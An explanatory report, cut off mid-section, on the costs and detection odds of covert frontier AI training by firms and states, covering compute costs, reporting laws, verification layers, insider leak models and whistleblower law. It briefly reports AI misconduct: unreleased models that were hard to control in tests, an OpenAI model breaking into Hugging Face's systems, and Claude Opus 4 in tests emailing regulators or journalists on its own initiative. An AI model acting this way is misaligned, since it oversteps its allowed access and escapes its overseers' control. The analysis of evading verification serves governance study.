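# Why private AI firms and states face different costs for secretly training frontier models

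## What secret training means and how its cost is compared

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or near the best capability of its time. A handful of private companies carry out most publicly known runs, but a government with enough chips and engineers could do the same. Either might want to keep a run secret. To do so, it has to keep the people who know about the run quiet, the site and its power may cost more, and the work may go more slowly. Discovery could also bring losses, such as fines and lost customers for a firm or sanctions for a state.

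These costs differ in kind, so they are hard to compare directly. One way to compare them is to ask how much more expensive than an open run a secret one would have to become before a firm or state gave up on hiding. Anyone who designs rules on AI training needs at least a rough answer for both, since a rule deters only actors for whom hiding is worth less than complying.

### What a frontier run costs at the end of 2026

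Training a language model means feeding it a very large amount of text and gradually adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, which are individual additions and multiplications. A recent frontier run takes around $10^{26}$ of them, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), and companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time.

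*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, estimates the count in two standard ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that peak the chips deliver (utilisation). The architecture method multiplies six by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The hardware method is more useful to outsiders because it works without access to the model, but it is imprecise even when a developer estimates its own run. For the larger Thomson model, using utilisation measured on a smaller model gave about 2.2 times as many operations as assuming 30% would have.

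The best itemised public cost estimate is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that the training run used 246 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip running for an hour). At rental prices of about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. A second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds electricity, also gave a median of $490 million. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch based these estimates on public statements from xAI, which it describes as often vague.

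The same run on 100,000 H100s would take a little over three months, and the cluster would draw up to about 170 megawatts on Epoch's assumptions about cooling and networking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts the power draw of a 100,000-chip cluster at 130 to 180 megawatts and its price at three to five billion dollars.

Grok 4 is seventeen months old, though, and the cost of the current frontier is harder to estimate. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, but that probably reflects what companies disclose more than what they train. The cost of frontier runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and seventeen months of such growth would turn $490 million into about $2.9 billion. The slower rate of 2.4-fold a year, which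 *Sovereign by necessity?* cites for the whole period since 2016, gives about $1.7 billion. But the same paper puts 2026-class programmes in the hundreds of millions and forecasts one to three billion per model only in late 2027 (partly on a consultancy's projections). Poleg's chart of Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* likewise put the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions in July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The extrapolations from Grok 4 are too high if it was unusually expensive for its date.

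So a reasonable range for the cost of one frontier training run at the end of 2026 is $0.5 billion to $3 billion. An itemised estimate supports the low end, but the high end is based only on a trend line.

This figure covers only the final training run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs used less than 25% of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. An actor that trains in secret may have to hide the experiments too, though it might need fewer of them if it can learn from the published work of others. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the two Chinese firms' stock-market filings. MiniMax fit the pattern and Z.ai did not, but a sample of three companies is too small to draw a conclusion.

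The figure also assumes that the chips do other paid work before and after the run, which is realistic for a large AI company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, with all chip types converted into "H100-equivalents", Anthropic used the computing capacity of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025 and OpenAI used that of 1.74 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of Anthropic's capacity for about nine days. It would cost about 5% of the company's compute spending for one quarter, which was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. An actor that has to build a cluster for one covert run and can't use it afterwards pays the full three to five billion dollars, compared with half a billion for a declared run.

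### Three kinds of secrecy

People use "secret training" for things that have little in common legally. For example, a company may train a model and decide not to release it, which is lawful and common.

A company may also cross a legal reporting threshold and fail to tell the authority named in the law. It is then withholding information that the authority has a right to.

A state may also promise other states that it will limit or disclose its training, then secretly break that promise. In that case, the parties with a right to know are foreign governments or an inspectorate they have set up together.

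Here, covert training means training hidden from someone who has a right to know of it, so a model is not covert just because it is unreleased. Declared training is training that the actor has reported to whoever holds that right. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" in nearly the same way, for self-reported uses of computing power. It divides the search for undeclared uses into checking that the use of known data centres is fully accounted for and checking that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The nine-day figure above is a reason to take the first check seriously, because a firm with a large fleet would not need a hidden data centre.

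### Who has a right to know today

Three laws set out most of what a frontier developer in Europe or the United States has to report.

| Law | Trigger | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ operations in training | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it |
| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework and a report at each release; serious incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, to the state |
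| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than $10^{26}$ operations, for large developers | A public safety framework; serious incidents to the state within 72 hours |

The thresholds are low by current standards. At Grok 4's cost per operation, $10^{25}$ operations cost about $10 million and $10^{26}$ about $100 million. This fits the little that companies have said about their own models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took $3.4\times10^{25}$ operations, based on Anthropic's comments that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The first model above $10^{26}$ in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the trend at the time implied about 30 by the start of 2027. Frontier training runs are now well above both thresholds, but smaller developers can be far below them. The larger Thomson model used $4.6\times10^{23}$ operations, about a twentieth of the European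 threshold, and its developer concluded that the stricter tier of the Act did not apply.

These laws impose a narrower duty than announcing training. The European notice comes closest, because it is due once the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the Act applies to models that a provider places on the European market. It excludes research and development before that point, as well as systems for purely military, defence or national-security use. A firm that trained a model and never offered it in Europe would probably owe the Commission nothing. California's law covers risks even from models that a developer uses only internally, and it protects employees who report dangers, but the state receives summaries of risk assessments and no notice that a run has begun.

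In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned and ongoing training above $10^{26}$ operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no comparably broad federal requirement appears to have replaced it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt development that stays in-house.

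At the end of 2026, no public agreement between states limits training. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether the parties to five families of possible agreements could check each other's compliance. It concludes that agreements to pool resources for a shared project are already verifiable. It also concludes that rules on what data centres compute, which would include a limit on training, could not be verified if states tried today but could be after five years of serious effort.

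This makes the comparison lopsided. A firm can already commit covert training under existing laws, though only in fairly specific ways. A state that trains a frontier model in a classified facility today breaks no promise about training, because it has made none. For states, the comparison therefore considers what hiding would cost if they had signed an agreement and meant to cheat.

### The sum

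Let $C$ be what a firm or state would spend on a frontier training run if it declared the run. Hiding the run raises that cost by a fraction $m$, the concealment premium, so the secret run costs $(1+m)C$. For example, if $m$ is 0.5, secret training costs 50% more.

Let $V$ be the value of the model to the actor if the run stays hidden. The detection probability $p$ is the chance that someone exposes the run before the actor has gained what it wanted. If that happens, the actor gets none of $V$ and suffers $L$. The loss if caught, $L$, covers all the harm from exposure, including fines, prison, lost business, sanctions, sabotage and a collapsed agreement. The lawful alternative, $D$, is the net value of the best thing the actor could do openly instead.

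Hiding pays when

$$(1-p)V - pL - (1+m)C > D$$

That is, take the value of the model weighted by the chance of keeping the secret, subtract the loss weighted by the chance of exposure, subtract the bill for the covert run, and see whether the remainder beats the open option. Solving for the $m$ at which the two sides are equal gives the break-even premium:

$$m^* = \frac{(1-p)V - pL - D}{C} - 1$$

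If hiding really costs more than $m^*$, the actor does better in the open. A negative $m^*$ means that the actor wouldn't hide even if hiding were free. Setting $m$ to zero and solving for $p$ instead shows how much detection it takes to put off an actor that can hide at no extra cost. It gives up once

$$p > \frac{V - D - C}{V + L}$$

Since everything in $m^*$ is divided by $C$, an expected loss $pL$ equal to the cost of the run lowers $m^*$ by exactly 1, or 100 percentage points. For the same reason, a valuable model that is cheap to train can support a very large premium, so anyone who looks only at the extra cost of secrecy will misjudge whether that cost deters secret training.

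The lawful alternative does more work than it seems to. Say the actor is free to declare the very same run, and the open model would bring in a gross value $V_o$. Then $D = V_o - C$, and the break-even premium becomes

$$m^* = \frac{(1-p)V - pL - V_o}{C}$$

This is positive only if the secret model is worth enough more than the open one to outweigh the risk of exposure. That seems unlikely for most commercial models, since companies earn money from them by selling access. Developers are tempted to hide a run mainly when rules forbid it, delay it or attach expensive conditions, because such rules lower $D$. They can also be tempted by uses that are worth more when nobody knows about them, and states probably have more such uses than companies do.

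$m$ is the total of many smaller items, some of which are less important than they sound, such as off-grid power. Epoch assumed 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for Grok 4, so electricity made up roughly 5 to 13% of the cost of the run, and paying double for it would add only about 0.05 to 0.13 to $m$. The data centre appears to have run mostly on mobile gas turbines anyway, even though the run wasn't secret. A cluster with no use after the covert run, at three to five billion dollars compared with half a billion, would by itself raise $m$ to between 5 and 9.

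### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people offend when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The expected benefit depends on the income from the offense, the probability of conviction and the penalty if convicted. For a risk-neutral offender, a 10% rise in the probability of conviction has the same deterrent effect as a 10% rise in the penalty.

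That equivalence fails here because Becker's offender keeps the income even when caught, while an actor caught training secretly loses the model. A 10% rise in $p$ lowers the actor's expected payoff by a tenth of $p(V+L)$, while a 10% rise in $L$ lowers it by a tenth of $pL$. Raising the probability of detection therefore always deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, and much more when the penalty is small relative to the value of the model. Even if $L$ were zero, an actor that could hide for free would give up once $p$ passed $1-(C+D)/V$.

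How far this holds depends on whether exposure takes the model away. A regulator may be able to order a firm to stop using its model, but a foreign government usually can't do that to a state, and a state that has finished training still has the model after exposure. The definition of $p$ partly accounts for this by counting only exposure that comes in time. Losses from later exposure then have to be subtracted from $V$, or the calculation will overstate the gain from training secretly.

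The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell supplied the other half of the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Earlier work in their field had mostly assumed either participants who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or malicious ones who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell described a type in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat only if unlikely to be caught. A protocol against such an adversary has to catch each attempt with some minimum probability, which they called the deterrence factor. This makes the protocol much more efficient than one that has to make cheating impossible. The threshold for $p$ above is the deterrence factor that a rule on training would need.

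Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that they consider largely independent, among them security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. If layer $i$ catches a covert run with probability $p_i$, and the layers really are independent, then together they catch it with probability

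$$p = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$$

Six layers that each independently caught one run in four would together catch about 82%. The one-in-four rate is only illustrative, because Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of the personnel-based layers unclear and think the technical ones could be circumvented until research advances. It is also doubtful that all the layers are independent. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews both depend on how loyal the staff are, so an actor that has chosen its staff well weakens both.

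### Delay

Delay is also part of the cost, because hidden work is likely to be slower. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that finishes six months late has to be about 2.2 times as large to hold the same place relative to its rivals. An analyst can enter this as a lower $V$, because the model is worth less by the time it exists, or as a higher $m$, because the actor pays for a bigger run to catch up. The analyst should use only one of these adjustments, since using both would count the same loss twice.

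A secret project could fall far behind if it has to build a site from scratch. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and at that pace of growth the frontier run becomes 25 times larger in two years. These data centres also cost about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Smaller sites can be built much faster. Ostrovsky mentions that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, though xAI was building openly.

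An actor with too few chips could train for longer instead. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and has also estimated the maximum useful length of a run. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so beyond that length a developer would do better to start later with better tools. A longer run also gives insiders (anyone who knows enough to expose it) and foreign intelligence services more time to reveal or detect it. With a constant chance $h$ of detection each month, the detection probability over $T$ months is $1-(1-h)^T$.

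Waiting a year does cut the cost of a training run of fixed size by about a third, because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. For a company that sells access to its best model, that saving does little to make up for the delay, since customers can move to a competitor that has overtaken it. A state that wants a model for one particular task, and doesn't much mind whether a better one is on sale, could find a year's delay tolerable.

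## Employees, departures and whistleblower law at AI firms

A firm's own staff know about a covert run before any regulator or supplier does, and the firm can't stop them from leaving. The probability of detection depends on how many insiders there are, how likely each one is to talk in a given year, and how long the secret has to last. The duration is much easier to estimate than the other two. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about three months on 100,000 H100s, so with preparation and some use of the finished model, the secret would probably have to last one to two years.

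### Who has to know

AI companies don't normally say how many people know about their unreleased models, so the evidence is indirect. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, credited about 200 people, including data annotators and compliance staff, in its December 2024 report on the V3 model. Google credited more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5, but a list that long probably includes many people who only worked on products around the model. In a 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the model had taken hundreds of people to build. A colleague guessed that five to ten people could by then retrain the older GPT-4.

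The split below is a rough guess that fits those figures.

| Group | What they would know | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | The model's design, data and results | 25 | 600 |
| Infrastructure | Which chips were busy, and for how long | 10 | 200 |
| Security and IT | Who had access to what | 5 | 80 |
| Finance | What the run cost | 3 | 40 |
| Legal and policy | What the firm told regulators | 3 | 40 |
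| Executives and directors | That the firm chose not to declare the run | 4 | 40 |
| Total | | 50 | 1,000 |

Employees can know about a training run without knowing that it is covert. Hundreds of engineers could work on a model and assume that the legal department had sent the required notice, while only a few lawyers and executives would know that it hadn't.

Engineers who know the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate the operations used and compare them with the legal thresholds. The EU AI Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, the category defined by its threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, so an engineer could notice that a model was missing. But a model could be missing lawfully if the firm never meant to offer it in Europe. Many potential whistleblowers would therefore be unsure whether there was anything to report,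 which would probably make them less likely to talk.

### From a headcount to a probability

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple model of how secrets leak, mainly to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out long ago. The model is useful here because it links the number of insiders to the chance of exposure.

Let $\varphi$ be the chance that one insider exposes the secret in a year, on purpose or by accident. If $N$ insiders act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is $(1-\varphi)^N$, so the chance that at least one doesn't is $1-(1-\varphi)^N$. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. Over $t$ years, the chance of exposure by insiders is then

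$$p_{\text{staff}} = 1-\exp\left(-t\left[1-(1-\varphi)^N\right]\right)$$

With 1,000 insiders and a leak rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ per insider per year, the chance of exposure within five years is about 2%. If the leak rate is 100 times higher, the chance rises to 81%.

| Insiders | Low rate, 1 year | Low rate, 5 years | High rate, 1 year | High rate, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
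| 200 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 7% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 28% | 81% |

The original paper applied the same formula to groups that shrink over time, which made the calculated chance of exposure rise and then fall. A cumulative probability can't fall, because a secret that has been exposed stays exposed. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by integrating the yearly rate over time. The formula for a constant $N$ didn't change, and Grimes (2021) used it again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

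The corrected formula still caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63%, however many people know, because the bracket can't exceed 1. The 2021 paper works in weeks, which mostly removes this cap. Using weekly steps raises the 81% to 86%, so the choice of time unit matters far less than the choice of $\varphi$.

### Why the leak rate may not carry over

Grimes estimated the rate $\varphi$ from three secrets that came out. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and solved for $\varphi$.

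- PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. With 30,000 insiders, this gives $4.09\times10^{-6}$.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin had become an effective cure. With 6,700 insiders, this gives $4.20\times10^{-6}$.
- Misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory went on for about six years after the FBI had learned of it. With 500 insiders, this gives $2.45\times10^{-4}$, about 60 times the PRISM rate.

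The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes accepts that far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. Grimes overcounted deliberately, because a low $\varphi$ favours the conspirators and the aim was to show that large conspiracies fail even then. An analyst who wants a realistic estimate for a firm has no reason to use such a low rate. If only 300 people at the NSA knew, the rate would be 100 times higher, at about $4\times10^{-4}$. The whole gap between 2% and 81% could therefore come from a disagreement about who counted as an insider at the NSA.

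There is also a bias in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, and that nobody knows how many others never did. A sample of exposed secrets makes people look more likely to leak than they are. Grimes concedes that this is possible but expects the overcounting of insiders to outweigh it. For corporate fraud, at least, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales later estimated how many cases stay hidden, calculating that only about a third of frauds at large US companies come to light.

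Hagen's other objections matter more for some firms than for others. One, which Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith and refines, is that none of the three whistleblowers belonged to the conspiracy. Frederic Whitehurst had played no part in the misconduct he reported at the FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. At an AI company, the person who talks might be an engineer on another team who wonders why a large cluster is unavailable. Even if the project is restricted to 50 people, others could still work it out.

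Hagen also notes that a leak doesn't always expose a secret, since people may ignore it or the organisation may deny it. This objection is weaker when the leak goes to a regulator. The California attorney general can demand documents, and a firm that denies a training run still has to explain what its chips were doing.

A conspiracy that only needs secrecy for a while can succeed even if it is exposed later. The detection probability already excludes such late exposure, so the one-year columns in the table are more relevant than the five-year ones.

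### What AI company staff have done so far

The best recent evidence that staff talk about unreleased models is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published in November by the news site Axios. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been hard to control in tests, and that some colleagues wanted to stop training new models entirely.

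As a crude check on $\varphi$, suppose that all two dozen were employees and that the two companies had 20,000 staff between them, a deliberately high guess. Then about one employee in 800 talked to a single reporter about a single subject, which is around 300 times Grimes's lowest yearly rate.

Putting this number straight into the formula would be a mistake, partly because some of the sources worked outside the companies. Keeping a model unreleased is also lawful, so the people who talked to Axios risked their jobs but weren't accusing their employer of an offence. Someone with evidence of an unlawful run would have both a stronger reason to speak and more to fear.

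Many staff seem to want more outside control. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Signing a letter with many others is much safer than exposing a secret alone, but the letter suggests that a covert training run would require silence from many people who sympathise with the rule it breaks.

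Companies can push back, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. According to the first reports, which Sinkewicz (2026) attributed to The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the case involved an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

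OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the firings. The company said in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. They also say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

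Whoever is right, other employees now have reason to think their employer may look at their phones. That should lower the leak rate. But the dismissals also led 20 members of Congress to send OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Grimes considers a similar case, in which conspirators vanish quickly from a group, and suggests that this could frighten the rest and make each of them more likely to talk. It isn't clear which effect is stronger at an AI company.

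According to the same congressional letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, months before one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The lawmakers say OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Congress about the incident. If a warning about a secret training run stayed inside a company for a few months, a run that takes only that long could finish before outsiders learned of it.

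A reasonable leak rate for an AI company is perhaps $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ per insider per year, well above Grimes's lowest figures and close to the FBI figure. With 200 insiders, two years and a rate of $4\times10^{-4}$, the chance of exposure by staff is 14%. The plausible range runs from 0.5%, with 50 insiders, one year and the low end of the rate, to 72%, with 1,000 insiders, two years and the high end.

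### What the law gives an employee who speaks

Most criticism of whistleblower law in AI concerns dangers that aren't illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that US protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, so someone who warns about a dangerous but lawful model may have no protection. This is less of a problem for covert training, which by definition breaches a duty to disclose. The difficulty is finding a law that covers both that breach and the employee who reports it.

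| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Breaches of the Act, or a catastrophic danger | None |
| New York labour law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | None |
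| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI employees | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger | None |
| SEC programme | Almost anyone with original information | Breaches of US securities law | 10–30% of sanctions above $1 million |

SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this high threshold, but the Act separately protects reports that a developer has broken the Act, with no minimum harm. A safety employee who learned that the firm had left a model out of the risk summaries it owes the state could rely on this second protection.

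The Act probably wouldn't protect an accountant or a data-centre engineer, because it covers only staff who work on critical safety risks. The accountant or engineer would have to rely on California's general labour code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government.

New York's RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower clause. The state's general labour law provides much of the missing protection, since it covers reports of dangers to the public as well as breaches of law.

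The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive prohibits retaliation, and once an employee shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. It also protects some people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time. But this helps only if the AI Act covers the training run.

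Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would bar clauses that commit people in advance to settling disputes in private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called Grassley's bill the strongest available. State protections, meanwhile, could get weaker. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Whether SB 53's whistleblower clause survived would depend on the wording.

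Confidentiality agreements restrict employees less than they appear to. A 2016 federal law gives employees immunity from liability for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected breach of law. The American laws in the table give much less protection to someone who goes to a journalist. Mills's sources talked even though they probably had little legal protection.

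### What silence is worth

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

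The $2 million is a rough price for one insider's silence. If a firm paid every insider that much extra, 50 insiders would cost $100 million, adding 0.03 to the concealment premium on a $3 billion run or 0.2 on a $0.5 billion run. With 1,000 insiders, the cost would be $2 billion, adding 0.7 or 4 to the premium on the same runs.

The true extra cost is probably lower, because staff already hold equity that would lose value if the run became public, which gives them a reason to stay silent at no further cost to the firm. But Kokotajlo was prepared to lose the money, so a payment of this size can't guarantee everyone's silence. The greatest risk comes from the insiders who care least about their equity, and a firm can't easily identify them in advance.

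The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) encourages reporting by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In 2023 it paid one person $279 million. Its rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. The programme covers securities law, not AI rules, so an employee would have to show that the firm had misled investors, for instance by hiding an unlawful training run that mattered to its value. Mills mentions that Anthropic is now a listed company, which makes this route more relevant.

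The AI laws offer whistleblowers no comparable payment. Even if California paid a whistleblower 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the $300,000 would be less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to reveal fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers from fraud against it, and 14% in other industries.

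Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but a threefold difference is large. If a similar reward for reporting covert training tripled the leak rate, the 14% chance in the example above would rise to about 35%.

In 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly. The law can compensate some of them, but usually only after years of litigation, and a researcher who has been out of the field that long may struggle to return.

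### Departures

Employees who leave an AI firm take what they know with them. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's new employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures are more than a year old and cover all staff. If insiders on a secret project left at the same rate, Anthropic would lose about 11% of them a year and OpenAI about 18%.

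A constant $N$ therefore undercounts the people who know, because a firm that replaces everyone who leaves keeps the same number of insiders on its payroll while the number of former insiders grows. The corrected version of Grimes's model can account for this by letting $N$ rise over time. With 1,000 initial insiders and the higher leak rate, the chance of exposure over five years rises from 81% with a constant $N$ to 86% at Anthropic's departure rate and 89% at OpenAI's. Over one year, the difference is only a few percentage points.

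This assumes that former employees are as likely to talk as current ones, but they may well be more likely to. They no longer depend on the firm for a salary, and some left because they disagreed with it. The non-disparagement terms that Kokotajlo refused were an attempt to control this group, and OpenAI's retreat made such terms harder to use.

Many departing employees also join a competitor. California doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can switch laboratories within days. Trade-secret law still forbids the researcher from sharing technical details, but the new employer would almost certainly learn that a rival had trained a much larger model than it had declared. A competitor that follows the rules has an obvious reason to report the rival to the regulator. A competitor might hesitate if it was hiding something similar or didn't want to explain how it knew.

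A firm can slow departures by deferring some pay for several years, but frontier companies already do this for ordinary commercial reasons. Keeping staff for a short covert run may therefore cost little extra. However, researchers who can't publish the work or mention it to a future employer will probably want something in return, and they will want more the longer the project lasts.

### Fewer people in the room

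Automation could greatly reduce the number of insiders. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research and development will be fully automated by 2028. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, made a simple forecast in which over 99% of these tasks are automated by 2032. In one open-ended safety research project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time.

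In Grimes's model, when the risk of exposure is small, it falls almost in proportion to the number of insiders. At the higher leak rate, cutting insiders from 1,000 to 100 reduces the chance of exposure from 81% to 18% over five years, and from 28% to 4% over one year. A smaller team probably also lowers $\varphi$, since it is easier to select for loyalty and cheaper to pay.

Most of the reduction would come from research and engineering, the largest group in the table. Automating experiments doesn't replace the lawyers who decide what to tell a regulator, or the people who notice that thousands of chips are unavailable to paying customers. Automation may eventually replace some finance and security staff, but companies have so far been more eager to automate research.

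The automated researchers might also disclose the secret training. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by the company it was working for. The settings were artificial, and the model had access to email and instructions to act boldly. A firm could try to train this behaviour out of its models, but whoever did that work would also become an insider.

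## Investors, auditors, suppliers and customers who could notice

Outsiders as well as staff might expose a firm's covert training run. The firm raises money from investors, rents chips and data centres from suppliers, pays an auditor to check its accounts and sells computing capacity to customers. Some of these outsiders have a duty to ask questions, but almost none have a duty to tell an AI regulator what they find.

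| Outsider | What they would see | Duty to ask | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors and lenders | Total spending, and the firm's assurance that it obeys the law | Only directors and underwriters | None |
| Auditor | Contracts, invoices and payments | Whether the accounts are right | Signs of illegal acts, to the board and sometimes to the SEC |
| Cloud provider | Which chips were busy, and for how long | None about an American customer's training | None |
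| Chip maker | Deliveries and repairs | Who the buyer is, under export rules | None |
| Insurer | The firm's answers on its application | None | None |
| Customers | Slower service or less capacity | Only some regulated firms, such as banks | None |

A covert training run may not cause any new payment for investors or auditors to notice, because the firm may already owe the money for the compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases and owes much of it however little it uses. One of these contracts, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). A run the size of Grok 4's, at about $0.5 billion, would use 12 days of that contract. SpaceX would presumably charge the same amount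 if the chips trained a declared model or sat idle.

### Which AI companies are listed

Most leading developers are now listed or owned by listed companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which has been listed for two decades, and Meta has been listed since 2012. Anthropic listed in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed that June. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, while DeepSeek still appears to be private.

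OpenAI is the largest exception. It took its first step towards a listing in June, when it confidentially filed IPO paperwork with the SEC (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). The company expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026, quoting its president, Greg Brockman). A confidential filing lets SEC staff read the draft prospectus months before the public can.

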